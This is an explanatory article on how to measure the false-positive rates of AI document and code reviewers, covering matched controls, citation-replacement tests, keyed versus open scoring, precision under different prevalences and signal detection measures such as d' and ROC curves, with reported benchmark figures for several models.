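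Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, give the hypothetical example of a doctor considering a test for bacterial infection in patients with symptoms such as a cough or sore throat. One study compared infected patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic with controls from an orthopaedic clinic. The test detected 97% of infections and gave a false positive for 3% of the controls. In a study of the general population, the same test detected 72% of infections and gave a false positive for 8% of people without one. If 10% of the doctor's patients have a bacterial infection, a positive result is correct 78% of the time based on the clinic figures, but only 50% of the time based on the general population figures.

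The controls from the orthopaedic clinic were too easy because they had little in common with infected patients. Usher-Smith and colleagues explain that few markers are specific to one disease, so false positives tend to come from conditions similar to the one doctors are looking for. A blood marker for heart failure, for example, can also rise with kidney failure. In contract review, an uncapped exception that the contract properly allows can cause the same kind of false positive.

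The size of the effect varies widely. In *Evidence of bias and variation in diagnostic accuracy studies*, Rutjes, Reitsma and colleagues (2006) analysed 487 studies of medical tests. They used the diagnostic odds ratio, which divides the odds of a positive result in sick people by the odds in healthy people. Studies with severe cases and healthy controls had the highest estimates, with a ratio 4.9 times that of other studies. But the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.6 to 37.3, so the data are also compatible with no effect. In *Diagnostic performance of Xpert-based assays for spinal tuberculosis* (2026), leaving out four studies whose controls were not suspected of having the disease barely changed the results. That test detects DNA from the tuberculosis bacterium, which people without the disease are unlikely to carry, whereas AI reviewers have no equally specific marker for a contradiction.

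Difficult controls are also the ones whose soundness people are most likely to dispute. For example, a contract could leave clauses 9 and 17 as they were and resolve the clash with a rule on its last page that later clauses prevail over earlier ones. That would be an excellent test of whether the reviewer reads the whole document, but some lawyers would still call clause 9 a drafting defect. A set of only difficult controls would also overstate how often the reviewer raises false alarms on ordinary contracts.

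### Three controls for each outdated citation

Shah and colleagues designed their controls to expose particular shortcuts. From the eligible pairs in the RFC index, they randomly drew 48 in which one document replaced the other. For example, RFC 6342, on the use of IPv6 in mobile networks, appeared in August 2011 and replaced RFC 6312, published a month earlier under the same title. Each test item contained a question about which document specified a given subject on a given date, and an answer for the reviewer to check. The reviewer also saw both documents' titles, publication dates and abstracts, but no sentence saying that one had replaced the other. Each pair gave one defective answer and three controls.

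| Answer to be checked | Correct? | Shortcut that this item exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Cites the old RFC, on a date after its replacement | No | Passing every answer |
| Successor citation: cites the new RFC on the same date | Yes | Objecting whenever two versions are present |
| Date control: cites the old RFC, on a date before the new one existed | Yes | Objecting to old documents whatever the date |
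| Decoy: cites a different old RFC, which a newer one amends but does not replace | Yes | Objecting whenever a newer document covers the same subject |

As before, a catch counted only if the reviewer gave the right reason. For the controls, the figures below include only objections that a document was out of date or not yet published.

| Reviewer, with both texts | Outdated citations caught (of 48) | Successor citations flagged (of 48) | Date controls flagged (of 48) | Decoys flagged (of 48) |
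|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 46 | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 0 | 3 | 9 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 31 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

With only successor citations and date controls, all four reviewers would have seemed to raise almost no false alarms. The decoys raise the false-alarm rate to between 13% and 19%. The easier controls were still useful because a different model, Qwen 2.5 32B, failed them. It flagged most of the date controls in a pilot, and it also flagged 23 of the 48 successor citations.

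Shah and colleagues then added a line from a record of replacements, as a company might do to help its reviewer. With a correct record, the four reviewers each caught 47 or 48 of the 48 outdated citations, and all but Claude stopped flagging decoys. But a simple program that looks up the RFC in the record would catch all 48 and flag no controls, so the test had become too easy to show whether the reviewers could judge anything for themselves.

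The team deleted 24 of the 48 replacements from the record, so the record listed those 24 old RFCs as still in force. The team presented this damaged record in four ways. The table shows how many of the 24 affected citations each reviewer caught.

| Reviewer | Texts only | Record: "in force" | Record: "no replacement recorded" | "Unverified note" | Record with warning that it is incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
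| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 24 | 23 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 18 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

Every reviewer did worse with the damaged record than with no record, and most of the missed citations passed without comment. The wording "no replacement recorded" was literally true, but it lowered performance nearly as much. Deleting a second random set of replacements gave the same pattern, although half of the items were the same as in the first set. Some of the missed citations may have passed without comment because the reply format had no code for a conflict between the record and the texts. When the team added one, Gemini used it for 14 of the 24 citations, Gemma for 3, GPT-5.5 for 2 and Claude for none.

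The decoys help explain the recovery in the last two columns. With the "in force" record, GPT-5.5 flagged no decoys. With the warning, it flagged 8, as many as with the texts alone, and Gemini went from none back to 6. The record was right about every decoy, so a reviewer that weighed it against the texts had no reason to flag more of them. GPT-5.5 and Gemini seem to have switched from trusting the record to ignoring it, and without controls this change would have looked like a pure improvement.

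After the runs, Shah and colleagues discovered a weakness in the decoys. They had matched decoys to replacements by publication date, title similarity and, where possible, technical area, but not by how similar the two abstracts in each pair were. A replacement usually repeats much of the old abstract, while an amendment does not. Among pairs with nearly identical titles, the median abstract similarity was 0.80 for replacements and 0.17 for decoys, where 1 means identical. A reviewer could therefore tell most replacements from decoys by comparing the wording of the abstracts.

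The reviewers seem to have done something like this. GPT-5.5 flagged 3 of the 7 same-title decoys whose abstracts overlapped noticeably, but only 5 of the other 26, and the other three models showed the same tendency. The groups are very small, and the team chose the cutoff between them after seeing the data. The team also hesitates to call this a shortcut, because a repeated abstract is good evidence of replacement in this collection. It would be poor evidence in a collection of contracts, where an amendment may look nothing like the agreement it changes.

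Even the publisher's record did not settle every case. All four reviewers flagged the decoy in which RFC 8210 introduces a new version of a routing protocol. The index lists this as an amendment, so the old document remains in force and the flag counts as false. But the index shows whether an RFC has been replaced, while the reviewers had to judge which document specifies the protocol, and an engineer could reasonably prefer the newer version.

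### Validating a control set

People who check controls should do so without seeing the AI reviewer's flags. Ransohoff and Feinstein similarly advised doctors to establish the true diagnosis independently of the test. Lijmer and colleagues (1999) found that studies somewhat overestimated a test's performance when the people who established the diagnosis knew the test result. The diagnostic odds ratio was 1.3 times as high (confidence interval 1.0 to 1.9).

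Testers should also check controls that no reviewer flagged. In medicine, *A systematic review classifies sources of bias and variation* (2013) found consistent evidence of bias in studies that gave the definitive test to only some of the patients. Suppose the testers in the earlier 50-contract example check only the contracts that each reviewer flagged, and drop those with a real conflict. Reviewer A is left with 3 false positives among 34 contracts, or 9%, close to its true rate of 10%. Reviewer B is left with 6 among 44, or 14%, although its true rate is 20%. B's measured rate falls further because the 14 contracts whose conflicts it missed stay in the set and count as correct passes.

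A procedure that guards against the problems above could run as follows.

1. Define the kind of defect before choosing any documents, and decide the doubtful cases in writing. Use the same definition for the answer key and for the reviewer's instructions, so that the reviewer isn't searching for errors that the key ignores.
2. Choose documents like those in actual use. Include some with features that resemble the defect, and report the results for these separately.
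3. Check every document in the form that the reviewer will receive, after any conversion and with its appendices.
4. Confirm that each planted change creates a defect and that its control does not have it. Selvam and Ghosh required their altered passages to read naturally, to change the correct answer, to agree with each other, to contain no trace of the original fact, and to contradict the original passages. Of 300 sets of alterations, 25 failed at least one of these checks.
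5. Have two people with the right expertise search every control independently, and a third settle their disagreements. Mix in some documents with planted defects to see how much the searchers miss. If they find 18 of 20 planted defects and also 9 real ones, about one more real defect probably remains, assuming that real defects are no harder to find.
6. Run several strong AI reviewers on the controls, preferably not the ones under test. Give their flags to the checkers together with passages that no reviewer flagged, without revealing which are which. Correct any real defect in both versions of the matched pair.
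7. Try to separate the controls from the defective documents with simple programs that use only length, keywords or the similarity of two texts. A comparison of abstracts would have revealed the weakness in the RFC decoys before any model ran.
8. Fix the set before the scored runs. If a real defect still comes to light afterwards, correct the answer key and score every reviewer again, including those that missed it.

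## Which false positives are counted, and out of what

Researchers use the term "false-positive rate" for at least four quantities, which differ in what they count and what they divide it by. Two studies can therefore analyse the same reviews of the same documents and correctly calculate very different rates, one below 1% and the other 40%.

Suppose an AI reviewer reads 40 payroll contracts, 20 with a planted conflict and 20 controls. It compares 50 pairs of clauses in each contract, which makes 2,000 checks in all. It raises 30 flags: 18 correctly report a planted conflict, and 12 report conflicts that don't exist. Three of the false flags are in defective contracts. The other nine are in five of the controls, with five flags in one badly formatted contract and one in each of the other four.

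| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Controls with a false flag, out of all controls | 5 of 20 | 25% |
| False claims, out of all checks | 12 of 2,000 | 0.6% |
| False flags, out of all flags | 12 of 30 | 40% |
| False flags per document | 12 in 40 | 0.3 |

The 25% of controls flagged is the false-positive rate to compare with a detection rate for whole documents, while the 40% is the share of flags that were false. The four numbers can change separately. If the reviewer compared 100 pairs of clauses per contract instead of 50 and raised the same flags, the rate per check would halve, but lawyers would have just as many false flags to dismiss. If it reported only 9 of the planted conflicts instead of 18, the false share of flags would rise from 40% to 57% with no new false flags. If it merged its five false flags on the badly formatted contract into one, the number of false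 flags per document would fall to 0.2, but the share of controls flagged would stay at 25%.

The gap can be just as wide with real data. In 2025 AAAI, a large AI conference, gave each of the 22,977 papers in its full review one AI-written review alongside the human ones. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes a check for citations of non-existent papers in these reviews. The team ran the 1,356 citations in 100 of the reviews through a checking tool, which labelled 8 "unsure" and 2 "fake". They looked up all ten and found that nine were correct and one named the wrong venue. If both labels count as flags, the tool wrongly flagged 0.7% of the citations, but 90% of its flags were wrong. If only "fake" counts, the second figure drops to 50%, because the citation with the wrong venue was one of the two labelled "fake".

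### Twelve AI reviewers and thirty preprints

*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) measured detection and false flags for the same systems on real papers. It used 15 astrophysics preprints posted on one day in April 2026 and 15 machine-learning preprints posted on one day in July. Both days were after every model's knowledge cut-off, so the models could not have seen the papers in training.

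The reviewers read four versions of each paper, the unaltered original and three with four planted errors each. Each set of four had one citation error, one numerical error, one mathematical error, and one general error. The errors ranged from subtle to blatant. A subtle one replaced "effect" with "affect", while a blatant one changed the number of dwarf galaxies in an abstract from 14 to 140, although a table in the paper still listed 14. One astrophysics paper had too few equations for the mathematical errors, so there were 357 planted errors in total instead of 360.

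Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each reviewed the papers with two prompts. The simple prompt was a one-sentence request for a referee report, and the detailed prompt had almost 6,000 words of instructions. Claude Code, an agent that can run programs and fetch papers, used the same two prompts. The other four systems were three publicly available reviewers and Skepthical, the team's own system, which combines models from three companies and checks some claims with programs.

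A panel of three models decided whether a review had identified each planted error. The unaltered copies needed a different procedure, because a real preprint may well contain real errors. GPT-4.1 went through each review and picked out the clear assertions of an error, leaving aside hesitant remarks and matters of interpretation. The next step depended on the type of flag:

- For a citation, two models read the cited paper and gave a verdict, and a third broke ties.
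- For a number, GPT-4.1 turned the flag into a calculation, a separate call confirmed that the numbers appeared in the paper, and a program did the sum.
- For mathematics, Skepthical's own mathematics module checked the claim with computer algebra and an analysis of units.
- For general issues, three models read the whole paper and voted.

Each flag was classified as a confirmed issue, a false positive or ambiguous. Zubeldia and colleagues' false-positive rate is the share of all flags on the unaltered copies that were clear false positives. Ambiguous flags count in the denominator but not the numerator, so the rate is lower when judges label a flag ambiguous instead of false.

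| Reviewer and prompt | Astrophysics: errors detected | Astrophysics: false share of flags | Machine learning: errors detected | Machine learning: false share of flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, simple | 36.7% | 1.0% | 43.9% | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, detailed | 53.3% | 5.2% | 72.2% | 11.5% |
| GPT-5.5, simple | 60.5% | 8.7% | 63.9% | 9.2% |
| GPT-5.5, detailed | 61.3% | 3.4% | 81.1% | 13.0% |
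| Gemini 3.1 Pro, simple | 11.9% | 7.0% | 11.1% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, detailed | 37.3% | 5.6% | 51.1% | 22.7% |
| Claude Code, simple | 28.8% | 7.4% | 34.4% | 7.4% |
| Claude Code, detailed | 61.0% | 3.5% | 73.3% | 6.8% |
| Skepthical | 70.6% | 2.8% | 76.7% | 4.0% |

The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, which the team ran only on astrophysics, detected 40.7% of the errors, and fewer than 9% of its flags were false. The other two public reviewers, both small open-weight models trained for reviewing, found under 3% of the errors in either field and had the highest shares of false flags of all the reviewers.

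Skepthical does well on both measures. Only 3 of its 106 flags on the astrophysics originals were clearly false, and 4 of its 99 on the machine-learning ones. Its lead in detection is less secure. With a short, 471-word prompt that just named the four kinds of error and gave brief examples, GPT-5.5 detected 68.9% of the astrophysics errors, which is not significantly different from Skepthical's 70.6%. But 17.1% of GPT-5.5's flags were false with that prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 detected almost the same share of the astrophysics errors with the short prompt as with the detailed one (52.5% and 53.3%), but 19.3% of its flags were false with the short prompt, compared with 5.2% with the detailed one.

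Most of the extra false flags concerned mathematics, which was the least reliable category throughout. Across the stronger systems, 30% of mathematics flags in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning were judged false in adjudication, compared with 3% of flags about general issues. Mathematics accounted for half of the false positives in both fields. A reviewer can therefore have a low overall rate because it is careful or only because it seldom comments on mathematics. The single models with the simple prompt raised almost no mathematical or numerical flags on the unaltered papers, and the lowest rate in each field came from one of them.

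The exact figures for mathematics are somewhat uncertain because they depend on verdicts from Skepthical's module that no person checked. When Skepthical reviewed the altered astrophysics papers, the section that this module wrote identified only 7 of the 31 mathematical errors that the full reviews identified. Checking a stated objection is easier than finding an error, so the module may be better as a judge than as a reviewer, but it may still have rejected some sound objections. Skepthical's own score may also benefit, since some of its mathematics flags had already passed through the same module.

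### Fewer false flags and a higher rate

On the machine-learning papers, the detailed prompt reduced the number of false flags GPT-5.5 raised. The false share of its flags still rose from 9.2% to 13.0%, because its total number of flags fell by a larger proportion.

| GPT-5.5 on 15 unaltered machine-learning papers | Simple prompt | Detailed prompt |
|---|---|---|
| False flags | 12 | 9 |
| Other flags (confirmed or ambiguous) | 119 | 60 |
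| All flags | 131 | 69 |
| False share of flags | 9.2% | 13.0% |
| False flags per paper | 0.8 | 0.6 |

The rate rose because the other flags fell by half. With the detailed prompt, the models made far fewer remarks about general issues, and those remarks are rarely wrong. An author who has to answer every flag would get fewer than five per paper instead of almost nine, with slightly fewer false ones among them, and GPT-5.5 also detected more of the planted errors. By those standards the detailed prompt is better, and the false share of flags points the wrong way. The author does lose about four other remarks per paper, though, and whether that is a loss depends on how useful they were. (The difference between 12 and 9 could also easily be chance.)

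These counts don't show how many of the 15 papers got a false flag. Nine false flags could all be in one paper or spread across nine, so the share of controls flagged could be anywhere from 7% to 60%. Calculating the exact share requires the records for each paper.

### Keyed and open scoring

Zubeldia and colleagues used *open scoring*, checking every clear flag on an unaltered paper, whatever the flag was about. Many studies instead use *keyed scoring*, which checks only whether a control was falsely flagged for the defect in its defective twin.

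The two methods can give very different false-positive rates for the same reviews. In the invented test, five of the 20 controls have false flags. In two of these, the reviewer says that the liability clauses conflict. In the other three, it only invents conflicts elsewhere, for example between clauses 4 and 6. Keyed scoring gives a rate of 10%, and open scoring gives 25%.

Nam, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Deterministic Integrity Gates for LLM-Assisted Clinical Manuscript Preparation*, used keyed scoring to test a set of programs that check medical manuscripts. The programs look for defects such as patient numbers that don't add up, or a claim about future risk in a study that observed people only once. The team planted 27 defects, one at a time, and ran the program designed for each defect on both the altered copy and the clean original. The programs caught all 27 and raised no false positives.

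Zero false positives means that no program reported its target defect on the clean version. Other signals were not counted. For example, the reference checker marks every reference as unverified when it has no internet connection, and the team excluded those marks because they were expected. That is reasonable in a test of whether each program responds to its own defect, but an author who received the whole report might count the marks as false alarms. Nam and colleagues also report a false alarm that the zero does not include. In one of their demonstrations, a study of obesity and diabetes, a program warned that the analysis might have neglected a confounding factor, although the analysis had adjusted for it. The program was designed for a different table layout.

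They also tested a language model with a general reviewing prompt on the 27 defects, and it found 11. Several of those it missed were outside the text it reviewed, in analysis scripts or a bibliography file. The published comparison reports only this model's detections, not its false flags on the clean manuscripts, so the 27 to 11 result doesn't show which approach would waste less of an author's time.

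Keyed scoring compares like with like, because a hit and a false positive are the same claim about the same two clauses, true in the defective document and false in the control. It also takes little work, and a real defect that the testers overlooked can't count as a false positive, since the judge ignores everything outside the key. Shah and colleagues used it for their outdated citations. But a reviewer that invents a defect outside the key in every control still has a keyed false-positive rate of zero, so that rate doesn't measure how many false flags a user will see.

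Open scoring can find those flags, but without an answer key, a judge has to decide whether each one is true. The computing cost is modest. Zubeldia and colleagues spent about $66 on judging the flags on the unaltered papers, and about three times as much on matching reviews to planted errors. Disagreement between judges is a harder problem. In that audit, the correlation between any two judges' verdicts was at least 0.90 when they had a key, but only 0.32 to 0.58 for general flags on unaltered papers.

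Zhang and Abernethy (2025), in *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs*, applied both kinds of scoring to the same models. Each model could report up to five problems in each of 245 papers that had been withdrawn by their authors because of a specific error. The keyed score was the share of papers in which a model found that error. The open score was precision, the share of reported problems that two AI judges both accepted as real. OpenAI's o3 had the better keyed score, 48.2% against 39.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but Gemini had the higher precision, 35.2% against 29.5%. Precision depended heavily on the judge. Gemini's would have been 70.7% if Gemini had been the only judge, and 39.7% if o3 had been.

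Empty reviews also complicate the count, because precision is undefined when nothing is flagged. Zhang and Abernethy excluded such reviews. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reported no problem in 64.9% of the papers, so its precision of 36.4%, the highest in the study, covers only the rest. OpenHands' *The Verification Stack* (2026) describes a code-review tool whose makers count every empty review as 100% precise. By that convention, Claude's average precision would have been about 78%, even though all the papers had a serious error and every empty review missed one.

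### Right verdict, wrong reason

A test that records only "defective" or "sound" for each document counts any flag on a defective document as a hit, even if the reviewer named a defect that the document doesn't have.

The earlier test of fifty matched pairs produced 45 flags on defective contracts and 15 on controls. If the flags could concern any clauses, and the testers read the reasons and found that 9 of the 45 named a conflict that isn't there, the detection rate would fall from 90% to 72%. The false share of flags would rise from 25% to 40%, while the false-positive rate would stay at 30%.

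Tests on computer code suggest that such cases are common. *Beyond True or False* (2026) gave language models code with a known security flaw and the same code after a repair. Of the 2,394 correct verdicts, 725 (30.3%) rested on wrong reasoning. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (2026) found that errors at six stages of the models' reasoning about security flaws were almost equally common behind correct and incorrect verdicts. If that holds more widely, a correct verdict is poor evidence that the reviewer understood the defect.

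When reports are scored on the reasons they give, the scorer needs a rule for reports that mix true and false claims. In *Everything You Wanted to Know About LLM-based Vulnerability Detection* (2025), the judge had to accept an explanation that included the known flaw, even if it also mentioned unrelated issues. This rule avoids penalizing a reviewer for finding a second real flaw, but it also rewards a reviewer for listing as many possible flaws as it can.

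*Beyond True or False* counts a correct verdict on flawed code as a miss if the reason is wrong. On repaired code, it does not count a false positive if the model raises a concern other than the repaired flaw. Each rule makes sense alone, since repaired code may well have other flaws. But under both rules, a reviewer that invented an unrelated flaw in every piece of code would score no hits and no false positives, the same as a reviewer that never flagged anything. Testers would have to count the invented flaws separately to tell the two apart.

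### Prevalence and precision

Defects are often much rarer in actual use than in a test set. Bayes' rule, a formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, converts the rates from a test into the share of flagged documents that really are defective. If *d* is the detection rate, *f* the false-positive rate and *p* the prevalence, that share is

$$P(\text{defective} \mid \text{flagged}) = \frac{dp}{dp + f(1-p)}.$$

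The numerator is the share of all documents that are defective and flagged, and the denominator adds those that are sound and flagged. For a reviewer with a 90% detection rate and a 10% false-positive rate, 1,000 contracts would give these results:

| Prevalence | Defective contracts flagged | Sound contracts flagged | Share of flagged contracts that are defective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 450 | 50 | 90% |
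| 20% | 180 | 80 | 69% |
| 5% | 45 | 95 | 32% |
| 1% | 9 | 99 | 8% |

The reviewer is equally good in every row, but at 5% prevalence there are 19 sound contracts for each defective one, so a 10% false-positive rate produces more false alarms than hits. For 90% of flagged contracts to be defective, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.5%. An unflagged contract is more likely to be sound when defects are rare. At 50% prevalence, one unflagged contract in ten is defective, compared with about one in 170 at 5%.

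This is why Nam and colleagues report detection and false positives but not precision, which would have reflected how many defects they chose to plant. Conversely, readers can't calculate a tool's false-positive rate from its precision and detection rate without knowing the prevalence of defective documents. If 90% of the documents that a tool flags in use are defective, and it detects 90% of defective documents, its false-positive rate is 10% at 50% prevalence but about 0.5% at 5% prevalence.

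The formula also assumes that the reviewer performs the same in use as in the test, which may not be true if the controls were too easy. It gives the share of flagged documents that are defective, not the share of flags that are correct. The two are equal only if each flagged document has one flag and every flag on a defective document names a real defect.

Whether 32% is good enough depends on the costs. OpenAI's Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, compare what a correct flag saves a programmer with the cost of checking flags and the harm that false alarms do. If *q* is the probability that a flag is correct, *S* the saving from a correct flag, *V* the cost of checking any flag and *F* the further cost of a false alarm, a flag is worth showing when

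$$qS > V + (1-q)F.$$

Suppose a correct flag saves a lawyer 60 minutes, checking any flag takes 10, and a false alarm wastes another 5 through distraction. Flags then save time overall if more than about 23% of them are correct. If the reviewer in the table raised at most one flag per contract and never flagged a defective contract for the wrong reason, it would save time at 5% prevalence but waste time at 1%.

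### Figures from reviewers in use

Companies that use AI reviewers on real code rarely know which changes were free of defects, so they usually measure how programmers respond to the comments. Trębacz and colleagues report that programmers at OpenAI change their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. This is a percentage of all comments, and the remaining 47.3% are not all false. A programmer may agree with a comment but decide the change isn't worth making, or may change the code to satisfy a comment that was wrong. The team also tested its reviewer on issues that people had already confirmed, but notes that such a test cannot show whether new findings are correct.

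Other companies count resolved comments. *From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production* (2026) cites an estimate of nearly 40% for AutoCommenter, a Google tool that checks code against the company's written guidelines. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) cites 73.8% for a tool at the appliance maker Beko, but warns that closing a discussion does not mean a defect was repaired. A programmer can close a discussion because the comment was wrong. Beko's higher figure is therefore not evidence that its tool is more accurate than Google's.

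Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that the company's engineers mark less than 1% of its AI reviewer's findings as incorrect. The denominator is all findings, presumably including those that nobody marked either way. If engineers marked only one in ten of the wrong findings, the true share could be close to 10%. Anthropic also reports that 84% of changes with more than 1,000 lines get findings, 7.5 on average, compared with 31% of changes with fewer than 50 lines. The 31% is not a false-positive rate, because some of those small changes have bugs. In one case, the reviewer found that a one-line change would have broken a service's login system.

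Figures for a single tool can differ widely, as they do for Sashiko, an AI reviewer for proposed changes to the Linux kernel. According to its documentation, Sashiko detected 53.6% of the known bugs in a set of 1,000 past changes, and limited manual checks put its false positives "well within 20% range". The documentation doesn't specify what the 20% is a share of. In March 2026 the kernel maintainer Andrew Morton counted replies to emails in which he had passed on Sashiko's reviews (quoted in Stoakes, 2026, a reply on the kernel mailing list). Authors agreed in 22 cases that their code needed changes and said in 2 that it didn't, while 1 case was unclear.

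That is 88% of 25 replies, but the figure counts emails, and one email can pass on many comments. An email with one correct comment and nine wrong ones would count as a success. Another 10 to 15 emails had no reply yet, and if all of those reviews turned out to be useless, the share would fall to about 60%. A month later another kernel developer, quoted in an email by Morton (2026), put Sashiko's "batting average" at about .500, again without giving a denominator. These estimates may all be right. Morton added that he would be happy with a lot less than 50%, given how important it is to keep bugs out of Linux.

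The AAAI conference surveyed people about its AI reviews, and Biswas and colleagues received 5,834 questionnaires, 2,009 about an AI review and the rest about human ones. On a five-point scale, respondents rated the AI reviews 0.67 points higher than the human reviews for identifying technical errors. They also considered the AI reviews more likely to make technical errors of their own, by 0.22 points. The denominator is questionnaires from people who chose to answer, and each questionnaire covers a whole review, however many flags it contains. The team separately tested its system on 783 altered versions of published papers. The system found 63.9% of the planted errors, compared with 42.9% for a single simple prompt. The team did not report how often the system raised false flags on the unaltered papers.

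## Telling better discrimination from readier flagging

The AAAI system found more of the planted errors than the single prompt did. It may be better at telling altered papers from sound ones, or it may flag papers more readily, in which case it would also raise more false alarms on unaltered papers. Signal detection theory separates these explanations with two numbers, discrimination (d') and the criterion (c). Calculating either one requires both a detection rate and a false-positive rate.

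### Evidence and a threshold

Suppose that reading a contract gives an AI reviewer some amount of evidence that two clauses conflict. The amount varies among sound contracts. For example, the repaired payroll contract, with its cap and its uncapped exception, looks more suspicious than a sound contract with no liability clause. The amount also varies among defective contracts, because some conflicts are obvious and others are easy to overlook. Defective contracts produce more evidence on average, but some sound contracts look worse than some defective ones. The reviewer flags every contract whose evidence exceeds a threshold.

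*Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives the example of a psychologist who diagnoses attention deficit hyperactivity disorder in children who score 10 or more on a checklist. The evidence is the score and the threshold is 10, and both are visible. A language model's evidence is hidden and may not exist as a single quantity, but testers can infer where the threshold would lie from how often the model flags each kind of contract.

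The usual calculation assumes that the evidence in each group follows a bell curve and that both curves have the same spread, or standard deviation. It uses a function called z, which takes a percentage and gives the point on a bell curve with that percentage of the curve's area to its left, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1, and z(16%) is about −1.

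If a reviewer flags 10% of sound contracts, its threshold is 1.282 standard deviations above the average sound contract, because z(10%) is −1.282. If it also flags 70% of defective contracts, the same threshold is 0.524 below the average defective contract, because z(70%) is 0.524. The two averages are therefore 1.282 + 0.524, or about 1.81, standard deviations apart. That distance is d'. With *H* for the detection rate and *F* for the false-positive rate, the formulas are

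$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\frac{z(H) + z(F)}{2}.$$

The criterion *c* is the distance from the midpoint between the two averages to the threshold. A positive value means the reviewer requires more evidence than the midpoint before it flags a contract, and a negative value means it requires less. A reviewer that can't tell sound contracts from defective ones has a d' of 0, however many it flags.

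| Reviewer | Detection rate | False-positive rate | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 10% | 1.81 | 0.38 |
| B | 85% | 22% | 1.81 | −0.13 |
| C | 85% | 10% | 2.32 | 0.12 |

B finds more defects than A, but its d' is the same. On these assumptions, A would get B's results if it lowered its threshold. C finds as many defects as B with fewer than half the false alarms, so it discriminates better than either.

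A rise in detection from 70% to 85% can therefore mean different things. If the false-positive rate stays at 10%, the reviewer has become better at telling the two kinds of contract apart. If it rises to 22%, the reviewer only flags more readily. At 15%, d' is 2.07, so some of the gain comes from better discrimination and some from a lower threshold. Above 22%, discrimination has become worse even though the reviewer finds more defects. (With few controls, differences like these can also be chance.)

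The comparison is only fair if all the reviewers read the same documents. Suppose B's false-positive rate is 22% on difficult controls but would be only 10% on easier ones. If B were tested on the easier controls, it would get exactly C's numbers without any change in the reviewer.

Differences in threshold were a problem long before AI reviewers existed. Stanislaw and Todorov describe factory inspectors who find fewer faulty items as their shift goes on. This usually happens because their threshold rises, and remedies for a rising threshold would fail if the inspectors were instead getting worse at telling faulty items from good ones. Stanislaw and Todorov also recount that in 1949 a president of the Radiological Society of North America drew attention to radiologists who classified the same X-ray differently, which turned out to be partly because they used different thresholds. Radiologists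 then learned to examine every image with a low threshold and re-examine the suspicious ones with a high threshold.

### The detection curve

Each threshold gives a reviewer a detection rate and a false-positive rate. Plotting the first against the second for every threshold produces a curve, usually called the *receiver operating characteristic*, or ROC, curve. The table gives points on two such curves.

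| False-positive rate | Detection with d' = 1.81 (A and B) | Detection with d' = 2.32 (C) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 30% | 50% |
| 5% | 56% | 75% |
| 10% | 70% | 85% |
| 22% | 85% | 94% |
| 50% | 96% | 99% |

A test normally gives one point per reviewer, which is enough to draw these curves only because the calculation assumes their shape. Metz (2006), in *Receiver Operating Characteristic Analysis*, discusses this problem for medical scans. If scan B finds more disease than scan A but also raises more false alarms, B's curve may lie above A's, lie below it, or coincide with it, and two points aren't enough to tell which. Metz adds that describing a real curve takes at least two numbers, one for height and one for asymmetry. Two curves can also cross, so that one reviewer is better at a low false-positive rate and the other at a high one.

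Testers can get more points by asking the reviewer how confident it is that each document is defective, then counting detections and false positives at several cutoffs. This works best if the reviewer uses the whole scale. DeepSeek's average confidence in the backtest audits was between 0.91 and 0.95 in every role, and scores that close together may give only a few useful points.

The area under the curve summarises discrimination in one number, the probability that a randomly chosen defective document gets a higher score than a randomly chosen sound one. This is about 90% for A and B and 95% for C. The 68.8% for Opus 5 is a similar figure, but it compares the sound and tampered versions of the same research proposal, which the model rated separately. The area can mislead when two curves cross. Metz warns that the curve that is higher in the range of false-positive rates that matters in practice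 can have the smaller area.

### Detection minus false positives

Subtracting the false-positive rate from the detection rate is a simpler way to allow for false alarms. This gives 60 percentage points for A, 63 for B and 75 for C. It correctly ranks C first, but it also ranks B above A, although the two differ only in their thresholds.

The gap between A and B is small because both thresholds are near the middle. If A were strict enough to flag only 1% of sound contracts, it would detect 30% of the defective ones, and the difference between its detection and false-positive rates would fall to 29 points. If it flagged half of the sound contracts, the difference would be 46 points. Stanislaw and Todorov point out that this difference depends on both discrimination and readiness to flag.

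Another correction comes from a theory in which a reviewer either definitely notices a defect or guesses. If it notices a share *p* of the defects and guesses "defective" at rate *F* otherwise, its detection rate is

$$H = p + (1-p)F.$$

By this formula, *p* is 67% for A and 81% for B, which makes B look much better. The formula predicts a straight line when detection is plotted against false positives. A chapter published by the National Academies reports that detection experiments produce a bowed curve instead, and gives this as one reason for rejecting the theory. Those experiments tested people, so AI reviewers could in principle differ. For example, a program that looks up replaced standards in a complete index either detects an outdated citation or doesn't.

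Subtracting the false-positive rate from the detection rate is still useful for some purposes. The difference is easy to interpret as how many more flags a reviewer raises per 100 defective documents than per 100 sound ones, and calculating it doesn't require assuming bell-curve distributions. But a rise of a few points in this difference is poor evidence that a reviewer has become better at telling the documents apart.

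### Choosing a threshold

A and B discriminate equally well, but a law firm may have good reason to prefer one of them. The choice depends on how common defects are and on how harmful a missed defect is compared with a false alarm.

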